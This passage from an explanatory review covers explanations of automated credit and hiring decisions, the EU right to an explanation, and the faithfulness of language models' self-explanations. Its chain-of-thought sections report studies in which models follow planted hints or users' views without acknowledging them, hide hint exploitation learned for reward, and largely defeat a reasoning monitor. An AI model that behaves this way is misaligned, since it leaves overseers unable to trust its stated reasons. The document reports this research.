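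This is difficult to guarantee. A company can pick whichever true counterfactual suits it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". They want companies to give the explanation that best shows why the decision came out as it did. Huang and Grote reply that this would not be enough for Kenji, because race could give him grounds for complaint without being the main reason he was rejected.

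Ruling out discrimination also takes many tests, because somebody has to change features in combination as well as one at a time. A model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten yes-or-no features that the employer is not allowed to use, there are 1,023 sets of changes to test for each person.

### Changing the outcome or disputing it

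The applicant could use the sentence about her debt in two ways. If she still owes the debt, she can pay it off and apply again. Researchers call this recourse. She accepts that the bank judged her correctly and changes her situation to get a different decision. If she paid the debt off last year, she can tell the bank that its records are wrong. This is contestation. She argues that the bank misjudged her and should change its decision without her having to change anything.

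A counterfactual meant for recourse has to cite features that people can change, such as debt, while one meant to support a discrimination complaint usually has to cite features they cannot easily change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual will not serve both purposes.

Even when used for recourse, a counterfactual does not show how to bring the change about. Suppose another applicant has a low income and high debt but a long record in her job, and scores 40. With a higher income she would score 70. But if she moves to a better-paid job, she loses 5 points for her short time in it and scores 65. She still gets the loan, but if the pass mark were between 65 and 70, she could follow the advice and still be refused. This is because the search for the nearest input treats income and time in the job as if they could change independently.

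Huang and Grote distinguish the standard for triggering a review of a decision from the harder standard for overturning it. They adopt the easier one, so on their account information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make the bank reverse its decision. Evidence can meet the easier standard without meeting the harder one, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers.

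They also differ on whether the bank's interests conflict with the applicant's. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, because a company may not want anyone to find its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume shared interests, since a bank wants customers who will repay. Both views are plausible for the same bank, which gains from another good customer but not from admitting that its system is faulty.

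### The right to an explanation in EU law

Unlike the OECD's principles, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights that courts can enforce. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

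Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" for it only in recital 71, part of the introductory text. The Court of Justice settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The court in Vienna that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal. If so, the explanation was unfaithful, and she had no means of checking it.

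The Court of Justice held that she has a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" rules out an account that is merely plausible. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining.

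An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check its account. The Court of Justice did not require that list. It suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. "How far" arguably means describing more than the single nearest change that would have altered the result, but the judges left this to the Vienna court.

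The company had also cited trade secrecy. The Court of Justice held that a company raising this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person sees. Austria's general rule excluding access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

This is stricter than the OECD's 2024 text, which separated the account of factors and logic from the duty to enable challenges. The judges reconnected the two, reasoning that the information is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, and that they cannot fully use that right without understanding the reasons. But the OECD's principle covers any AI output that affects someone, while these GDPR rights do not apply when a human makes a real contribution to the decision.

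It is less clear whether existing methods produce what the law requires. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values and contrasting cases. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was very small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews, and it relied on how people understood the GDPR before the judgment. Still, a refused borrower is unlikely to understand an explanation that specialists struggle with.

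#### Which rights apply now

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, is one of two newer laws that add to the GDPR. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, Article 18(8) lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation, give her view and request a review, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive works through national laws, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

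Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess credit. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it should matter most when a person makes the decision with the help of an AI system.

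The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has made the position of Article 86 less certain. It changed the AI Act's timetable on 27 July 2026 but did not postpone this right. Under the amended timetable in *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts, which do not include Chapter IX, the chapter containing Article 86.

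The list does include the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not apply to systems like credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. Both readings are defensible, so until a court decides or December 2027 arrives, it is safer for her to rely on the GDPR. The Omnibus leaves her GDPR rights intact. The amended AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions on special uses of personal data.

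| Provision | What the person can ask for | Which decisions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of how the company used her data to reach the result | Fully automated, with significant effects | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, and a chance to contest | The same, where the company relies on a contract or consent | Applies |
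| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An explanation, a hearing for her view, and a review | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | National laws due to apply since 20 November |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | Not postponed, but the rules defining "high-risk" are |

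### Why an odd explanation rarely proves a refusal wrong

These laws give the applicant an explanation and a hearing, but she still needs grounds for her complaint. People often suggest that she will notice when an explanation makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so something seems to be wrong with the model.

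The model was easy to criticize because the researchers had deliberately let it overfit. It was right 68% of the time, whereas approving everybody in the same data would have been right about 70%. But the example is still a good test of what an absurd explanation proves.

To answer that, Freiesleben and colleagues separate what the bank wants to know from what it can estimate. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that people with features *x* repay, and let τ be the threshold the bank has chosen. By its own standard, the bank should approve an applicant if *p*(*x*) > τ. In practice it has only a model's estimate of *p*, and its record of *x* may contain errors. A complaint can therefore establish four different things, with the strongest at the top:

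| Level | What has gone wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank refused someone whose true features justify approval at its own threshold | False data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
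| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for someone with similar features | LIME weights that conflict with a correct intuition |

Counterfactuals reach only the third row. Suppose applicants have a single feature between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the correct threshold for approval is 0.5. A faulty model approves only applicants above 0.25 and up to 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.2, and her counterfactual is a similar applicant at 0.26, whom it approves. She is right to object that such similar people should get the same decision, but both should have been refused, so the model's mistake was approving the other applicant. To contest her refusal successfully, she would need a further reason to think that the approval was correct and the refusal was not.

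LIME establishes even less. At 0.6, the same model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true probability goes up. LIME reports the fall accurately, and the applicant can fairly say that the slope is in the wrong direction. Yet the model correctly approves everyone from 0.5 to 0.7, so only its estimated probabilities are wrong. Even this conclusion holds only if LIME's simple formula fits the model well enough and the features it varies are independent of each other.

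Anchors is another method from the inventors of LIME. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases. Under the first bank's rule, "low income and high debt" is a perfect anchor for refusal, since nobody with both gets a loan. An applicant might object that people with large savings deserve approval even if they have low income and high debt. If she is right, and some such people exist, the bank is misjudging some of the people it refuses. Freiesleben and colleagues show that it may still be judging her correctly, but the person in their counterexample does not meet the conditions of the intuitive rule, which here is the savings rule. If our applicant does have large savings and that rule is correct, her refusal is wrong, and the anchor isn't needed to show this.

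All of this assumes that the intuition is correct, and often it is not. Someone with a very high income might be irregularly self-employed and so less likely to repay, and a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old.

The argument covers only complaints that the bank predicted badly. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, where Huang and Grote think counterfactuals help most. If Kenji learns that he would have got the job had he been white, he does not need to show that the model misjudged how well he would work. In other cases, a counterfactual is not enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness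 did not matter for the work.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

**False data.** Suppose the bank wrongly recorded the applicant's debt as high. Her true score is 65, so the bank should have approved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that she can contest the decision if she can show her true data, the corrected data change the decision, and the model decides correctly when its data are right. Correcting an error about her time in the job would not be enough to change the decision. The assumption that the model decides correctly is strong, but the bank can hardly reject it without doubting its own model.

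A counterfactual is a poor way to find such errors. If the bank had mentioned her income, she would have learned nothing about the false debt record. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank should show people their data and ask whether it is correct. The Court of Justice pointed out that the GDPR already gives people access to their data for this purpose, separately from the right to an explanation.

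Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a model learned from past loans. Training involves some arbitrary choices, such as the seed for the random number generator, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individual applicants. This disagreement is called predictive multiplicity, and a collection of such models is often called a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses contradict each other. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to come from the same selection process, because equally accurate models may not fit the bank's background knowledge equally well.

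Their theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that the process produces a model that is wrong about a particular person:

P(wrong) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

If 4 of 10 equally good models approve the applicant, the estimated bound is min{0.4, 0.6} = 0.4. The proof considers the two possible truths. If approval is correct, the refusing models are wrong, and they make up 0.6 of the total. If refusal is correct, the approving models are wrong, and they make up 0.4. The chance of error is therefore at least 0.4 either way. This relies on several assumptions:

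- The bank's model is a random draw from the process, and the bank has no good reason to think it better than the others.
- The applicant's data are correct.
- The ten models are independent random draws from the same process, chosen without regard to her case.

The 40% probability describes the process before anyone knows which model it will produce, so it would be a mistake to tell the applicant that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. Once a model has refused her, that refusal is either right or wrong, and the theorem does not show which is more likely. The estimate is also rough because it comes from only ten models. By the usual 95% standard, 4 approvals out of 10 are compatible with a true share between about 12% and 74%.

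Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can warrant a reversal, but on its own it seems better suited to triggering a review, since six of the ten models still produce a refusal. She should also see the spread of the estimates, because the 4 out of 10 figure doesn't show how far apart they are. If all ten are very close to the threshold, she is a borderline case, but if some put her risk very low and others very high, the bank knows very little about her and has a much weaker basis for refusing.

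People can contest a decision with facts the model did not consider, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating can show her professor drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The applicant might show the bank a signed contract for a better-paid job. Given what the bank now knows, the model may have been wrong about her even if it was right about people with her recorded features.

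They support it with a theorem that ideal predictions from more evidence never lead to more wrong decisions on average. The theorem holds in general only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose a bank lends to people who are more than 85% likely to repay, and every applicant looks 90% likely. It lends to everyone and is wrong about 10% of them. New evidence then shows that half are certain to repay and half are 80% likely. The bank refuses the less certain half, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong about 40% of all applicants. It may still prefer this result, because its high threshold implies that it minds a default much more than a lost customer. So more evidence serves the bank's aims, but an applicant cannot assume that it will lead to fewer mistaken refusals.

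In practice the applicant has to persuade somebody that her job contract makes enough difference, because the bank has no model that includes it. A counterfactual can help her by showing which pattern to rebut. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can make this argument only because he knows what the model relied on, and only if he knows enough medicine.

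### Letting people question the model

Both papers recommend letting people try their own inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access. The person names a limited set of relevant inputs, and the company reports what the model predicts for each. Our applicant could ask about her case without the debt, then without the short time in her job, and learn which of two suspected errors is worth pursuing. Kenji could ask about his race without waiting for the employer to bring it up. People also know things about themselves that an automatic search for counterfactuals could not take into account.

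The bank has some reason to worry. Its rule can give only eight results, so an applicant who knows her own score could work out the whole rule with seven more queries. Larger models take many more, but enough queries can let someone reconstruct a model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, although it might block one that a person needs. Some people would also use the answers to game the system, and well-off people are usually better able to do so.

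A limited number of queries does little for someone who doesn't know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it affected his test results. Huang and Grote suggest giving people case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes. They would help choose the questions, much as a doctor helps a patient describe a headache. Counterfactuals originally appealed because they are cheap and need no expert, and using case workers removes much of that appeal. The proposal has not been trialled, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

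Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this. Their case is strong for access to one's data and for submitting further facts, since Articles 15 and 22 provide for both, though a company need not agree that the new facts change anything. It is weaker for what-if access. The Court of Justice accepted that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but it did not require companies to let them run the model. The case is weakest for predictive multiplicity, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, which does not obviously include nine models it never used.

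## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

If a bank used a language model to judge loan applications, a refused applicant could ask the model for its reasons. The reply would be in ordinary language, and she could ask follow-up questions, which a list of Shapley values doesn't allow. Researchers call such an account a self-explanation. It is hard to find out whether the reasons in a self-explanation are the ones that affected the decision.

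A language model explains its answers the same way it writes everything else, by predicting words. Suppose a model has answered a woman's loan application with "refuse" and the bank asks why. The model then predicts text that would suitably follow the application, the refusal and the question. "Her debt is high for her income" is a likely continuation because people who refuse loans often write such things. It would be likely even if the refusal had depended on something else. No step checks the explanation against the computation that produced "refuse".

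While writing an explanation, a language model can draw on many of the intermediate results it calculated when it read the application, so information about the real cause of its answer may be available to it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) therefore go a little too far when they conclude, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. But nothing forces the model to use any such information. As they also point out, developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and models tend to agree with their users. Both tendencies favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

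### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Since each new word depends on the earlier ones, this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

Written-out reasoning doesn't always shape the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues that did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied a lot from task to task. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites newer work in which researchers read models' internal activity and found that the models often reached an answer early, then kept writing reasoning that no longer affected it.

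Even reasoning that shapes the answer can leave out something important. A model might weigh four options at length and pick the third without mentioning that the user had hinted at that option.

### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot directly observe the true cause of a model's answer, so they often introduce one themselves. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but their explanations generally gave other reasons.

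The later tests mostly work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written-out reasoning credits the hint.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the best-known results in its 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

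Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

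This is not good evidence of a big improvement since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied a broader standard. The standard greatly affects the rate. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. An alternative method, which accepted any matching phrase before turning to judges, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with the main judge's 53.9%. These rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but not for estimating how often a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

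A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. In 55.4% of them the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared nowhere. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used none of them in its 819 final answers. Some of this gap may be harmless, since the prompts asked the models only to select an answer. The word list also includes common words like "source" and "consistent", which may appear in long reasoning by chance.

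### Newer models and less obvious cues

Hints about professors and stolen answer keys are blunt. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to how people use AI agents. They asked 15 open-weight models, including the 2026 releases DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which opinions differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained a clue to the user's own views, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool (an outside program that the model calls). The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

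The researchers checked whether the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. All 15 models recorded this most often when the user's message contained a plain summary of those views, and least often when they had to infer the views from a tool's raw output. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed it for seven models and widened it for four.

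In some cases, the model may not have mentioned the user's views because they did not affect its answer. Answers matched those views only 43% to 58% of the time, so a fair number of the matches were probably coincidences. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the clue, but they could not remove it. Coincidences would lower the rates most where the clue had the least effect.

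They also tested how much the reasoning helps a reader detect tailored answers. A monitoring model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer improved its score by at most 0.02. A weaker monitor gained slightly more.

These are all open-weight models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest closed ones. Hint tests may also be becoming less useful for those models, because the tests can score only cases in which a hint changes the answer, and leading models increasingly ignore hints. In Young's study, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

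### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a test that does not need the model to fall for anything. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says it refused a loan because of high debt, the observer should expect it to look more kindly on a similar applicant without the debt. The test has four steps:

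1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same data, usually one that differs in no more than two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the new question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
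4. The first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

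Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. Three sets were medical, and the others covered income, employees who quit, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Five predictor models made the guesses. The tests ran in January 2026 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models available.

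Every model's explanations helped overall, with gains from 11% to 37%. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored highest, and the closed models showed no clear trend with size. The gain depended more on the subject than on size, averaging 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made prediction worse.

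A gain of 100% is not possible, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B. The model's explanations achieved 36%, less than half of that.

Explanations could also improve predictions without revealing anything about the particular model. When the predictors had no explanations, they expected the answer to change too often, and almost any sensible explanation might correct that bias. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

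| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models' own explanations did better than those from other models, even stronger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new, while Sonnet stressed her low salary in an entry-level job. The researchers then described a similar employee who had more education and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors got this right when they read each model's own explanation, and wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

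But the table can also support a more sceptical reading. Explanations from unrelated models produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was reasoning that any capable model would give for that answer, and only a small part was specific to the model being explained.

### Explanations that mislead

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates include cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so they probably overstate the harm the explanations did.

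In one of these cases, a version of the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it hits a barrier and kills the people inside, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it kills two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Opus cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm others, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians.

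The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. Both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but the results suggest that gender, which neither explanation mentioned, affected the choice.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her job as a manager as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, so the case doesn't show which one mattered, but Kenji, the rejected job applicant, would need this kind of information for a complaint.

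Such cases do not seem to be part of a general pattern of explanations hiding prejudice. Across the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features that matter most to the task. That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but some people's cases are exceptions.

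Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, recommend that users catch misleading explanations by cross-examining the model, for instance by asking what it would say if an assumption changed. They note that people also give mistaken accounts of their own reasons, and that others cope by testing those accounts. This is good advice, but if a user asks GPT-5.2 whether it would still continue with the genders swapped, the reply is just another self-explanation. It is better to put the swapped dilemma to the model in a new conversation and see what it chooses.

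### Whether predictive explanations are faithful

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats an explanation's value for prediction as a special case of faithfulness, and also as a way to measure usefulness. But an explanation can help people predict behavior without being faithful to what produced it. In the earlier example, the bank's rule ignores postcodes, but people in the applicant's postcode tend to have low incomes. "We refuse people from that postcode" would therefore predict many of the bank's decisions, even though it is false. Similarly, a model's claim that it adds numbers by carrying the one predicts its correct sums, even if tracing its internal workings reveals a different method.

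An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict the model's behavior. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their test to check. They would have to ask the model the same question many times and see whether its choices varied.

The result also depends on which new questions the researchers ask. The false postcode explanation would predict the model's answers well for typical applicants but fail for a rich applicant from the same street. So a successful prediction is some evidence of faithfulness, and the evidence gets stronger as the test covers more varied cases. For many purposes, prediction is what people want anyway. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately explains that it refuses a request if and only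 if the request contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but the explanation is valuable because an auditor can use it to predict where the model will refuse too much or too little.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the existing tests of faithfulness suit language models at all. They give three reasons:

- **Randomness.** The same model can give different answers and different explanations to the same prompt, so a single run proves little.
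- **Sensitivity to wording.** Removing a comma can change an answer. In a hint test, some models may switch because the prompt looks different, and then there is no influence from the hint's content to report.
- **Unnatural inputs.** Many tests delete the words that an explanation cites, much like the removal tests for attributions. A model may still guess the mood of a text after every emotional word has gone, or may refuse to answer.

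These doubts count more against hint tests and word deletion than against the work of Mayne and colleagues, who took their questions from real records in most of the data sets. They also estimated the effect of randomness for two models. When they tested three versions of the prompt on one model, the gains were similar, between 26% and 30%. The objection about single runs still applies to individual cases like the trolley problem.

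Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to also ask whether self-explanations are "actionable", meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor could treat a model's explanation as an argument and check it against the patient's records, and it would then matter less where the argument came from. But Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, and a good argument for refusing her would not tell her that.

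### Training models to give faithful explanations

Researchers who want to train models on faithful explanations have no examples that they know to be faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "pseudo-faithful" explanations, designed to be more faithful than the model's own.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a way to train models to explain their answers faithfully without using examples. They insert a word or phrase into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". They reward the model if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer,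 or leaves out one that did not. A model gains no advantage by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it.

The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the model mentions an insertion exactly when it mattered. Training raised this correlation in two models with 8 billion parameters from near zero to as high as 0.664, and up to 0.691 on kinds of question that were not in the training. The improvement is large but has two important limits.

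The skill hardly carried over from one kind of insertion to another. A Llama model trained on random words reached only 0.178 on phrases like "my teacher believes the answer is A". The reverse did not work, and neither did the same experiment with a Qwen model. Before training, Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions mattered, but they did not check again afterwards. They acknowledge that training may have changed the model's decisions, so some of the improvement could come from decisions moving toward the old labels.

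Training methods in this work often succeed only on a narrow set of tasks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite another training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions. They sought broader results by training on odd behaviour that arises naturally. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error fell to 1 in 30, showing that the misleading names had caused it.

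Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models got better at this, even on a new source of prompts and on planted hints, neither of which appeared in the training. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. The larger of two models improved from 59% to 68% accuracy at crediting hints, and the smaller one did not improve. On the natural cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

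This shortcoming is disappointing because a written explanation could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test. That would be more useful than the answer to a yes-or-no question about an edit, which anyone who can run the model can get by making the edit.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain "privileged access", a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. People know whether they are hungry without having to watch their own behaviour. If a model has such access, its explanations could contain information that no outside observer could work out from the same evidence.

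The usual test compares a model with a well-informed outsider. Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the first model's predictions were more accurate. Other tests found no such advantage. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

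Another test concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether a model can judge its own temperature better than another model that sees the same text. Apparently it can't. Models that have just written a deliberately "crazy" sentence tend to report a high temperature whatever the setting was. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the software applies the temperature after the network has done its calculation, so the network never receives the setting and could at best infer it from how unlikely the chosen words were.

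Mayne and colleagues conclude from the small advantage of models' own explanations that models have privileged access, and that their explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment does not establish this, because the outside models had not been trained on data about the model in question and had only happened to give the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues ran the stricter comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other model as well as that model predicted itself.

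The two results are compatible. A model that gives weight to salary will tend to do so both when it decides and when it explains, so its own explanation fits its decisions better than another model's would. Another model that has seen enough of those decisions can learn the same tendency. On this reading, the first model's advantage comes from its consistency and does not require it to observe its own workings.

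Privileged access may still exist for some tasks. Karvonen and colleagues tested only two small models, and they mention another study that found an advantage on planted hints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

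## Tracing an answer through the model's internal workings

Since a language model's account of itself may not match what it did, researchers also look for the causes of an answer inside the network. For this they need the model itself, because they have to read and change the numbers that its units pass to one another. The work usually has four stages:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record these numbers, which researchers call activations.
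2. Break the activations into features, meaning recurring patterns that each seem to stand for something, such as Texas or a number ending in 5.
3. Trace how the features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the output. Researchers call a group of connected features that does a particular job a circuit.
4. Change a feature inside the model and see whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

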